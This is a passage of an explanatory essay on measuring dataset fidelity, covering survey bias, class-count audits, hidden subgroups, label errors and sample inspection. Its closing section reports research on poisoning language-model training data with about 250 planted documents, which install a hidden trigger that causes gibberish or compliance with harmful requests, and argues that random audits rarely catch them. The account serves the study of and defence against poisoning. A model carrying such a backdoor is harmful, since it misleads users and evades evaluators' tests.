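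Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, used a similar point to defend it in *Big data, big problems* (2021), their response to an earlier version of the vaccine paper. They argued that they had designed the survey to detect trends and local outbreaks, not to estimate a national level. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did in late March, when its ranking was close to its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 people by summer. Yang and colleagues found that the survey's median effective sample size was about 10,000 for the weekly change in vaccination, compared with 15 for the level.

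Bradley and colleagues reply that the survey exaggerated the trend too. A simplified example from Reinhart and Tibshirani helps show how both findings can be right. The population is split into two equal groups, and people in the first are twice as likely to be vaccinated and four times as likely to answer the survey. When 20% of the first group are vaccinated, the true national rate is 15% and the survey's figure is 18%. When 80% are, the true rate is 60% and the survey's figure is 72%. The survey overstates every increase by a fifth, which is only a few points in any one week but adds up to a 12-point error by the time the true rate reaches 60%.

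In the same example, *ρ* nearly triples as the campaign proceeds, although nobody's willingness to answer has changed. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. A rising *ρ* therefore does not prove that collection is getting worse, and comparing *ρ* between places can mislead. Yang and colleagues found a *ρ* of 0.0040 for the Indian version of the Facebook survey, about half the American figure, but the Indian survey's typical error was 39 points because it had reached a far smaller share of a larger population.

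Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the calculated *ρ* includes any misreporting, because analysts obtain it by dividing the observed error by the other two factors. In their example, an interviewer is so intimidating that everybody claims to be vaccinated. Even a perfect random sample would then give a large *ρ*. The surveys worded their questions differently. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers, which may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Some of the 17 points could therefore come from misreporting rather than from who responded. Bradley and colleagues accept that their calculated *ρ* measures error in general, not just selection.

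Machine-learning researchers have begun to use the framework. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) uses it to explain why adding training data can fail to help. The identity applies most directly to test sets, because a test score is an average. It applies less directly to training sets, because a model that learns different patterns for different kinds of case may cope with skewed proportions. In the Californian income experiment, a deliberately skewed sample usually produced the better model for other states. Meng treats prediction for individuals as a separate and harder problem.

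### Why no score computed from the dataset alone can certify fidelity

Calculating *ρ* requires the values of the people missing from the dataset. *R*ᵢ equals 1 for everyone in the dataset, and a correlation can't be calculated for a variable that never varies. If *ρ* could be calculated from the records alone, anyone who also knew *N* and *σ* could calculate the exact error, subtract it, and learn the vaccination rate of people they had never contacted.

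The argument extends to every score computed from the data alone. Suppose a file contains 1,000 records, 700 of them for vaccinated people. It could be a representative sample from a city where 70% of people are vaccinated. An identical file could also come from a city where 50% are vaccinated, if vaccinated people were more willing to respond. Any such score must be the same in both cases, even though the file represents the first city accurately and badly distorts the second. A larger file wouldn't solve this problem.

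A dataset alone cannot prove its own fidelity, but some useful checks are still possible. Software can find impossible ages, duplicate records and contradictory entries without outside information. A few facts about the population can also put narrow limits on the true figure. If an analyst knows that a file covers 95% of a town's residents and that 70% of those recorded are vaccinated, the town's true rate must lie between 66.5% (if none of the missing residents are vaccinated) and 71.5% (if all of them are). But the analyst needs a source outside the file to know how many people live in the town.

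*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railways, states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative if the distribution of the population is unknown. It adds that engineers can sometimes detect that a set of images is *not* representative, for instance when new inputs fall outside the range of the training data. A dataset that passes such a check may still be unrepresentative.

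### Are representative image test sets impossible?

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, apply the identity to computer vision and conclude that representative test sets probably cannot be built in many domains. Their target population is every image that could be passed to the model. They cite 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound on the number of 1,200-by-1,200-pixel photographs a camera could take. The quantity *Y*ᵢ is whether the model labels image *i* correctly, so *ρ* here depends on the model as well as the dataset.

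Developers typically choose a list of classes and fill each one from search engines or their own photography. Goldman and Tsotsos identify this as quota sampling, a method that survey researchers have long known to be less reliable than random sampling. They then ask how wrong a test score could be. If the test set contains less than half the population, the largest possible value of *ρ*² is about *n*/(*N* − *n*). In the formula for the expected squared error this cancels the data-quantity factor, so the number of test images drops out and all that remains is

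$$\text{expected squared error} \le \sigma^2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The score could be off by as much as 50 percentage points, however many images the developers collect.

The derivation is sound, but the bound describes the worst case, in which the test set contains only images that the model gets right, or only images it gets wrong. The same bound for the Facebook survey would also be about 50 points, but the actual error was 17. A bound this loose means that a small error isn't guaranteed, but it isn't evidence that the error is large.

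A bigger problem is that Goldman and Tsotsos's numerical example holds *ρ* at 0.1 whatever the size of the test set, which their own bound rules out. They assume that the test set contains half the population, which gives a typical error of up to 5 points. They infer that being confident of an error within 5 points takes at least half of all images, or 5 × 10¹⁹ out of a population of 10²⁰. But by their bound, a test set of a billion images from that population could not have a *ρ* above about 0.000003. The 0.1 comes from a social science convention for what counts as a small correlation, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what counts as small for images.

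A more natural measure is how much likelier one kind of image is to enter the test set than another. Suppose that images the model gets right are 1.5 times as likely to be in the test set as images it gets wrong, perhaps because photographers prefer good light. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would then score about 86% on average (1.2/1.4). This average would be the same for a population of a million images or 10²⁰, and for a test set of a thousand images or a billion. The enormous number of possible images therefore does not cause the error, though Goldman and Tsotsos are right that collecting more images in the same way would not reduce it.

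The lack of a guarantee matters most where safety is at stake. Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to uses where someone must show that the failure rate is below a threshold, and they cite a standard for road vehicles of no more than one failure per hundred million hours of driving. An error of a tenth of a point in a test score would be far too large for that standard, and nobody can rule one out by looking at the test set. They also point to drops in accuracy when researchers tested classifiers on newly collected images, including a replication of the ImageNet test set. Because researchers measured these drops directly, they are better evidence of a problem than the bound is.

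Goldman and Tsotsos recommend judging a model by how it reaches its decisions instead of by its accuracy. That may catch a model that recognises ships by the water around them. But someone still has to choose the images used to examine the model's reasoning, and that choice can be biased too.

### What can be done, and what each remedy assumes

The most reliable remedy is to draw a random sample from a complete record, where one exists. In Goldman and Tsotsos's example, a hospital keeps every X-ray it took in a year, and the full collection or a random sample of it can represent the hospital's future X-rays if these don't change much from year to year. Applying the result to other hospitals in the area also requires assuming that their X-rays follow the same distribution. If the sample consists of people, those selected also have to respond. Yang and colleagues examined an Indian telephone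 survey that used random sampling and had about 2,700 respondents a week. It was more accurate than the Facebook survey but still off by 16 points, which gave it an effective sample size of 9.

When records are incomplete, the choice between datasets depends on both coverage and selection. Meng asks whether to trust a random survey of 1% of the population with a 60% response rate, or an administrative file that covers 80% of the population but was never designed as a sample. Comparing their data-quantity factors shows that the file gives the smaller error unless its *ρ* is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the file covered only half the population, the threshold would fall to about 13, because the advantage of a large dataset depends on its size relative to the population.

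Analysts can calculate the error directly when they have an outside benchmark, such as the CDC count, but benchmarks are rare and often arrive late. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) calculates the data defect correlation state by state for the 2024 US presidential election, which was possible only once the votes had been counted. A benchmark also covers just one quantity. Since June 2021, one American polling panel has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC count, which forces *ρ* for vaccination to zero. This corrects the vaccination figure, but the match is no longer evidence that anything else in the survey is right.

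Reweighting gives more influence to the kinds of case that the dataset has too few of. If a group makes up 10% of the records and 20% of the population, each of its records counts double. In the ideal version each record's weight is one divided by its probability of getting into the dataset. With weights, Meng's identity becomes

$$\text{error} = \rho_w \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f+CV^2}{f}} \times \sigma$$

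where *ρ*_w is the correlation between *Y* and the weighted version of *R*, and *CV* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Uneven weights make the middle factor larger, so weighting pays off only if it reduces the correlation by more than that.

Weighting a sample to match its population rests on strong assumptions. The analyst must know which traits determine whether a case is included in the dataset, and must have the population's true proportions from a trustworthy source. Every kind of case must have some chance of being included, because weighting cannot correct for a group with no records. Within each group, the cases in the dataset must resemble those that are missing.

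These assumptions failed in the vaccine surveys. The Facebook survey's weights ignored education, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted respondents but 39% of adults. In Household Pulse data from the same month, the vaccination rate was 39% for this group and 67% for people with postgraduate degrees. Applying the Household Pulse rates for all four education levels to the Facebook survey's mix of respondents raises the overall figure by about 3 points. The survey was off by about 11, so education explains some of the error but not most of it. Household Pulse did weight for education and race, and it was still 14 points too high in May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted Axios–Ipsos by age and gender only, as the Facebook survey had done, its error grew by just 1 point, so recruitment had mattered more than weighting.

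The prospects are worse for images. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that there is no census of images to weight a dataset towards, and that an image that is not online has no chance of entering a dataset scraped from the internet.

The last remedy, sensitivity analysis, checks whether the conclusion holds across a range of plausible values for *ρ*, but it doesn't reduce the error. Meng suggests taking the range from similar studies where the true value later became known, such as earlier elections. This assumes that people's willingness to respond carries over from one study to the next. The two-group example gives reason for caution, because *ρ* changed a great deal even though willingness stayed the same. For image datasets, there is hardly any record of past values of *ρ*.

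### What is the population for a general language model?

All of these remedies require a named target population. People use a general-purpose language model for everything from tax questions to poetry, so there are several possible target populations, and how far the same training data departs from its target depends on which one is chosen.

One possible population is the public web. If a developer drew pages at random from a large crawl of it, *ρ* would be close to zero for any question about the crawl, such as the share of its pages in Swahili. But most conversation never reaches the web, and some languages with millions of speakers have few pages there. If the population is everything people say and write, no list of it exists, so a random sample is impossible. Developers also depart from the web's proportions on purpose when they keep only text they consider educational, so a poor match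 with the web may be what they wanted.

Another candidate population is the set of requests that users will send, which suits a test set better than a training set. As with the hospital X-rays, a company that keeps a log could sample last month's requests at random, but the assumption that next month will be similar is less safe here. People stop asking for things that a model does badly and start asking for things it has just learned to do, so the population depends partly on the model.

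Delseny and colleagues, writing about vehicles and aircraft, define the population through the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. They say developers must restrict a model's use if that domain is not fully known. A general language model restricted in this way would no longer be general. A developer could still measure representativeness for narrower uses, such as answering patients' questions at one clinic, but would need a separate population and set of correlations for each.

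Even a perfect sample of text would be faithful only to what people have written, which may be false. A random sample of everything ever written about vaccines would contain rumours about as often as people have written them, and a model trained on it could learn them along with the facts.

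## Audits of class distributions: what counting categories misses

A common check on a labelled dataset is to count the items in each class. An auditor then compares the counts with equal shares, or with the shares that hold in the target population. The simplest summary is the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Entropy, used as a coverage score in the Californian income experiment, is highest when all the classes are the same size. A divergence can compare the dataset with any set of shares. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, let *p*ᵢ be the share of class *i* in the dataset and *q*ᵢ its share in the comparison:

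$$D = \sum_{i} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

*D* is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more. If the comparison gives every category an equal share, *D* is the highest possible entropy minus the dataset's entropy.

The choice of comparison can reverse the verdict. Suppose 1% of the people scanned at a clinic have a certain disease, and a team could assemble 1,000 scans in three ways:

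| Diseased / healthy | Imbalance ratio | *D* from equal shares | *D* from the clinic's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 100 / 900 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 10 / 990 | 99 | 0.64 | 0 |

Glauner, Valtchev and State (2018) add in *Impact of Biases in Big Data* that it is hard to say how large a divergence has to be to indicate a problem, and hard to extend the measure to data with many features of different kinds.

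### When balanced data is unlike the world

Suppose a model detects 90% of diseased scans (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). On the balanced set, it gives 450 correct positive results and 50 false alarms, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. Among 1,000 people at the clinic, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would find 9 of the 10 who are ill and raise 99 false alarms among the other 990. A positive result would then be right 9 times out of 108, or about 8% of the time.

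Class counts are most useful here because they are enough to correct the error. Without collecting new scans, the team can give each diseased scan a weight of 0.02 (its 1% share at the clinic divided by its 50% share in the dataset) and each healthy scan a weight of 1.98. The 450 correct results then count as 9 and the 50 false alarms as 99, which match the clinic's figures.

Counts also reveal classes that are too small to learn from or to test on. If the model detected 9 of the 10 diseased scans in the realistic set, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it detected 450 of 500, the interval would run from 87% to 92%. A team can therefore have good reason to balance a test set and reweight the results afterwards.

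Any reweighting requires that the team know the true prevalence and that the scans in each class resemble the clinic's. Glauner and colleagues include the second condition in their definition of class imbalance, in which two datasets differ in their class shares but not in the distribution of items within each class. When this condition holds, the class counts capture the whole mismatch. But the condition often fails, and counting classes cannot show whether it holds.

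### Equal totals can hide which things go together

Suppose the 500 diseased and 500 healthy scans came from two hospitals, 500 from each. In a good dataset, each hospital might supply 250 of each kind. In a terrible one, every diseased scan comes from one hospital's machine and every healthy scan from the other's. Both datasets have the same class totals and the same hospital totals, but a model trained on the terrible one can get a perfect test score by recognising the machine, without learning anything about the disease.

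A table of disease by hospital would reveal the problem, if someone had recorded the hospital and thought to make the table. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 190 pairs to check and about a million possible combinations of all 20.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. One condition is pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and can collapse it. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on the collection and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one.

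The usual score for such a model is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random film with the condition above a random film without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The cases without a drain matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign. Recognising the tube may explain only part of the gap, since untreated cases may also be smaller and harder to see. Either way, the overall AUC is a poor guide to how the model would do on new patients. Counting the 14 labels would not have revealed the gap, because "chest drain" isn't one of them.

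One remedy is to balance the joint counts as well as the totals. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using two sets of photographs of people: COCO, with labels for 80 kinds of object, and imSitu, with labels for activities such as cooking. They removed images until each label appeared about equally often with men and with women, then trained models to predict the labels. Next they measured how accurately a second program could guess the person's gender from the true labels and from the model's outputs, where random guessing would score 50%. To separate the model's bias from ordinary mistakes, they also calculated how accurate the program would be if the true labels contained as many random errors as the model made. They defined bias amplification as the program's accuracy on the model's outputs minus this figure.

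| Dataset | From true labels | From model outputs | From labels with random errors | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all images | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, all images | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels, but bias amplification hardly changed. Wang and colleagues think unlabelled features are the cause. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men, a model can learn to associate children with cooking. It can then predict cooking too often for women, even when equal numbers of men and women are cooking in the data.

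The result is somewhat weaker than the title suggests. Balancing made gender harder to predict from the model's outputs, by 7 points on COCO and 2 on imSitu. The comparison is also not quite like for like, because predictions from the outputs used the model's detailed numerical scores, while predictions from the labels used only a yes or no for each label. Some of the "amplification" could come from that extra detail. But on the balanced imSitu data the program still predicted gender correctly three times out of four, so equal counts clearly did not keep gender information out of the model's outputs. Balancing also cut the COCO images from 22,826 to 6,156, and the model's F1 fell from 54 to 43.

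### Rebalancing the people in ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, contains 2,832 categories of people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) describes an attempt by researchers connected with the project to make these categories more demographically balanced. The researchers excluded most of the categories before the balancing began. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 as offensive or sensitive. Online workers then rated how easy each remaining category was to picture, and only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5. Of these, 139 had the 100 images needed for further study.

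Workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 100 random images from each category. On average, only 6.2% of the images in a category showed someone with dark skin. The share was 66.4% for "rapper" and 51.9% for "first lady", where most of the photographs were of Michelle Obama. A category can therefore score well on skin colour by including dozens of pictures of one person.

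The researchers proposed a tool that would delete images from the larger groups until the groups' shares matched a target. They estimated that it could balance 131 categories by gender, 117 by skin colour and 81 by age. It would balance only one attribute at a time, because balancing two would leave too few images and could expose how the workers had classified individual people. The user would choose the target, and might want equal shares to get similar error rates for men and women, or census shares to mimic the real world.

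Deleting images also can't add the kinds of images that the search engines never returned. The "mother" category mainly shows women holding children, and the "beekeeper" category mainly shows people with bees, although mothers and beekeepers spend much of their time doing other things. These categories could match the census on gender, age and skin colour and still give a narrow picture of the people in them.

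### One label, several kinds of case

A class label can hide subclasses, such as beekeepers away from their bees. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the medical version of this problem hidden stratification. They measured it by having a radiologist add finer labels to existing test sets. One model for detecting hip fractures detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures.

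The same happened with MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A model trained on 13,942 cases had an AUC of 0.91 on 714 others. It scored 0.98 for images that showed metal hardware, which is easy to see, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Degenerative disease accounted for 43% of the abnormal cases and hardware for only 11%, so rarity was not the cause this time, and anyone counting the subclasses would have expected the model to do worse on hardware. But the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the model had learned from many wrong answers.

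People can only label subclasses they know exist, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find subclasses automatically. They grouped the test images by the model's internal representations and compared the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 84% of the cases in the low-error group had drains, against 17% in the high-error group. On MURA the groups barely differed, with hardware in 29% of one and 26% of the other.

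*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for separate results on each relevant subset, which requires metadata (records of facts such as the scanner or the patient's age) to identify the subsets. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method for exposing subgroups when metadata is incomplete or absent. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that methods that group images by a model's internal representations can miss some sources of error. Training encourages a model to ignore variations that don't matter for its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image, so the representations may omit these variations even when they cause errors.

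Checking one subgroup at a time can also mislead, because subgroups overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, accounted for overlaps between race, age, breast density and image features. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Race and density had no significant association with missed cases, although density affected false alarms.

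### Rebuilding ImageNet with the same classes

Building a dataset twice with the same classes, then comparing how well models do on each version, shows more directly what class counts miss. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for the standard ImageNet test, which has 1,000 classes. They took new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original team had used, with similar search terms and upload dates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then saw grids of 48 images and selected those in a given class, as in the original project. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who selected it, and a low value usually means that the image is confusing or wrongly labelled. Recht and colleagues chose ten images per class so that the selection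 frequencies matched those of the original test images.

Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Random variation could not explain these drops, because with 10,000 test images it amounts to about one point either way.

Each extra point a model gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of competition had tuned models to the particular images in the old test, since later models would then have gained less on the new test than on the old one.

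Recht and colleagues also built two other test sets from the same pool of photographs, again with ten correctly labelled images per class:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets are perfectly balanced, and any score based on class counts would be identical for them. Yet the choice of images within the classes changed accuracy by 14 points. That is about the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding the 2012 model AlexNet and a few designed to match it.

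The original test images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been about as easy as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* why it was harder. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people in general would select an image. The Flickr pool contained many poor images, and some of them scored high by chance. The original test images had already been selected for quality, so a high score among them was less likely to be due to chance.

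They compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will come up heads every time and be mistaken for matches. To expose the mistake, someone would have to flip those coins again rather than study the first ten flips more closely.

In a simplified version of the problem, the fraction of the new dataset that has the intended distribution of selection frequencies is

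$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

where *n* is the number of workers per image, and *α* and *β* describe the spread of quality in the pool. The rest is no better than the unfiltered pool. If *α* and *β* are both 2, ten workers give a dataset that is 71% as intended, and forty workers give one that is 91% as intended.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, so the new test was harder. Reweighting the new images to match the old ones on these better measurements cut the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two ways of correcting for the noise that remains with 40 workers reduced it further, to 4.6 points and 3.6 points (give or take 1.5). The last figure depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but even the 5.7-point estimate implies that about half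 of the original drop came from the replication itself.

The models' measured accuracy differed across the test sets, but their ranking stayed the same, which helps anyone who only wants to choose between them. Rankings aren't always this stable. In the poaching example, the ranking reversed because the rangers' errors followed a pattern that one of the models had learned.

### Guessing which dataset an image came from

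Many of the largest image collections have no classes to count. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced a test that doesn't need classes. They mixed images from twelve datasets and trained a program to identify which dataset each image came from. The program did much better than chance on new images, which it could not have done if the datasets were all random samples of the same visual world.

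Success at this game proves that the datasets differ, so at most one of them can be a random sample of the world. Failure would not prove that any of them is, because the datasets could share the same omissions.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger and more varied collections. Trained on a million images from each of three web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp), their model correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He randomly split a single collection into three, and accuracy on new images fell to chance. To check whether the model was relying on technical traces such as file compression, they also blurred the images, added noise and altered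 the colours. Accuracy stayed above 75% in every test, and they concluded that the model was using more than such traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that those tests had missed the subtle marks left by resizing. The collections contain images of different original sizes, which are all resized to one size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained models 1,000 artificial textures that depicted nothing. When the textures were 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the models assigned 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the models assigned about half to CC. This is strong evidence that image size accounts for a good part of the 84.7%.

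To measure differences in content alone, they used embeddings from DINOv2, a model trained to disregard changes of size and cropping. They clustered the images into three groups without using information about their sources, then matched the groups to the collections as well as possible. This placed only 47% of images in the right collection, so they conclude that the differences in content are small.

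That conclusion is probably too strong. The sorting program splits images along the largest differences, such as indoor against outdoor scenes, which may not be the ones that distinguish the collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on the same embeddings with source labels, and it identified the source correctly 67% of the time. Some of that accuracy could come from traces of image size that remain in the DINOv2 embeddings, so the true difference in content probably lies between the two figures.

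## Audits by inspecting a sample: what looking at some of the data can and cannot show

A class count depends on the accuracy of the labels, so auditors also look at the data itself. Nobody can read a hundred million documents, so auditors usually read a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

Suppose a fraction *p* of the items have some defect. Each randomly chosen item is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains at least one defective item is

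$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A random sample of 100 items has a 99.4% chance of including at least one defective item if 5% of the dataset is defective, but only a 9.5% chance if 0.1% is.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the defect rate *p* when an auditor finds no defects in *n* items. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a sample of *n* items would have no defects only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

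| Items inspected, none defective | Upper bound on the defect rate | Chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand defect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The size of the dataset doesn't matter as long as the sample is a small part of it. But the rule assumes the auditor recognises every defect. An auditor who notices only half the defects can find nothing wrong in 100 items even when the true rate is as high as 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of medical treatments, applies the rule to trials in which no patient came to harm, but also addresses how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

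An auditor who finds defects can estimate only roughly how common they are. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, consider a batch of 1,000 items in which 5% of the labels are wrong. Inspecting 100 of them gives an estimate of 5%, plus or minus 4 percentage points, and inspecting 200 narrows the margin to 2.75 points. An earlier survey led by Klie, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of the papers that used human annotators, only 18% reported an error rate. When dataset creators inspected only a subset, its median size was 200, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size.

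The survey's main cautionary example is TACRED, a dataset about relations between the people and things named in a text. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos later inspected every item and found that 23.9% were wrong. Sample size cannot explain the gap, although the survey uses it to argue for larger samples. Finding 20 errors in 300 items gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 10%, so the two teams must have chosen items differently or disagreed about what counts as an error.

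Checking whether a batch is good enough can take less work than estimating its error rate. In acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, the auditor chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable error rate in advance. In the sequential version, they check items one at a time and stop once the result is clear enough. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names, in which 6.4% of the sentences contain an error. With limits of 1% and 3%, the procedure rejected almost every sample, after about 92 sentences on average. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 803. The method saves less work when the true rate lies between the two limits. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews with 2% errors, it took about 460 inspections and the results were inconclusive.

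### When a hundred lines are enough

Small samples work well when defects are common. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues audited five public collections of text that software had gathered from the web and sorted by language. Their 51 volunteers, who together were proficient in about 70 languages, read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair. They found no correct sentences in 15 corpora, and in 87 less than half of the sample was usable. If none of 100 lines is correct, the rule of three implies that at most about 3% of the corpus is correct.

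In a collection called mC4, much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. In WikiMatrix, which pairs sentences with their supposed translations, about two thirds of the pairs in the average sample did not match. One English sentence in the audited data names Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister, while the Dutch sentence paired with it names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

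The samples made up no more than about 0.002% of any collection, and a native speaker could check 100 good English sentences in under two minutes. The ratings also had some validity, because across 21 languages the share of correct lines correlated at 0.44 with the quality of a translation model trained on similar data.

### Letting a model choose what people check

When errors are rarer, researchers can use a model to select what people check, as with the laser scans of roads. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten widely used datasets. For each dataset, they used a model to predict labels for items whose labels it had not trained on. From the predictions, they estimated how often each class was mislabeled as each of the others, then flagged the items for which the predictions most strongly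 favored a different label. Five online workers judged each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where workers judged only a random sample of the flagged items. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. These errors alone made up an average of 3.3% of the labels in the ten datasets, from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. The model flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 standard test images for people to check, and 2,916 of those had a wrong label.

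Checking only the examples a model flags is an efficient way to find errors but a poor way to count them. Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to review 1,934 ImageNet images, and the experts found errors in 41% of those a model had flagged and 16% of the others. Because the model had left 89% of the whole set unflagged, most of the errors were in unflagged images, and including them raised the estimated error rate for the set from 6% to nearly 20%. In more than half of the errors in unflagged images, the given label was correct but a second label was too, so fewer than one image in five shows something other than its label. Klie and colleagues recommend random samples for estimating error rates, because a sample chosen by a model can give a biased estimate.

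The choice of images may also have affected another result of the study. Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but on only the images with a clear correction, NASNet fell from 1st place to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. Northcutt and colleagues plausibly suggest that large models learn the patterns in labelling mistakes, but some of the reversal could come from the method. They used ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, to choose the images and propose the corrections, and ResNet-50 itself rose to 2nd place.

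### Rare items that matter

A rare defect that a sample misses can still matter, because its effect does not always depend on its share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of data poisoning where the absolute number matters instead. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the text that a developer will use for training. Here, the planted documents taught a language model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. Without the phrase the model behaved normally, so ordinary tests could easily miss the problem.

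The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

An attacker who needs only a fixed number of documents becomes harder to catch as the corpus grows. In a corpus of 100 million documents, an attacker's 250 documents would be 2.5 per million. Someone who reads 100 documents at random has a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding one of them. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 1.2 million documents (3/0.0000025). At a minute each, that would take 20,000 hours, or around ten years of full-time work. At least one existing corpus has 23.6 billion documents, and there they would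 have to read about 283 million.

An auditor may also read a planted document without recognising it. In Kreutzer and colleagues' audit, an average of 11% of the lines in each mC4 language sample were not language at all, so one more page of gibberish would not stand out. Other harmful data might look ordinary.

Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as bypassing safety measures. But Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained finished models further to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In another experiment, additional training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour. These findings affect how dangerous 250 documents are, but not how hard the documents are to find by sampling.

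### Inspectors who disagree

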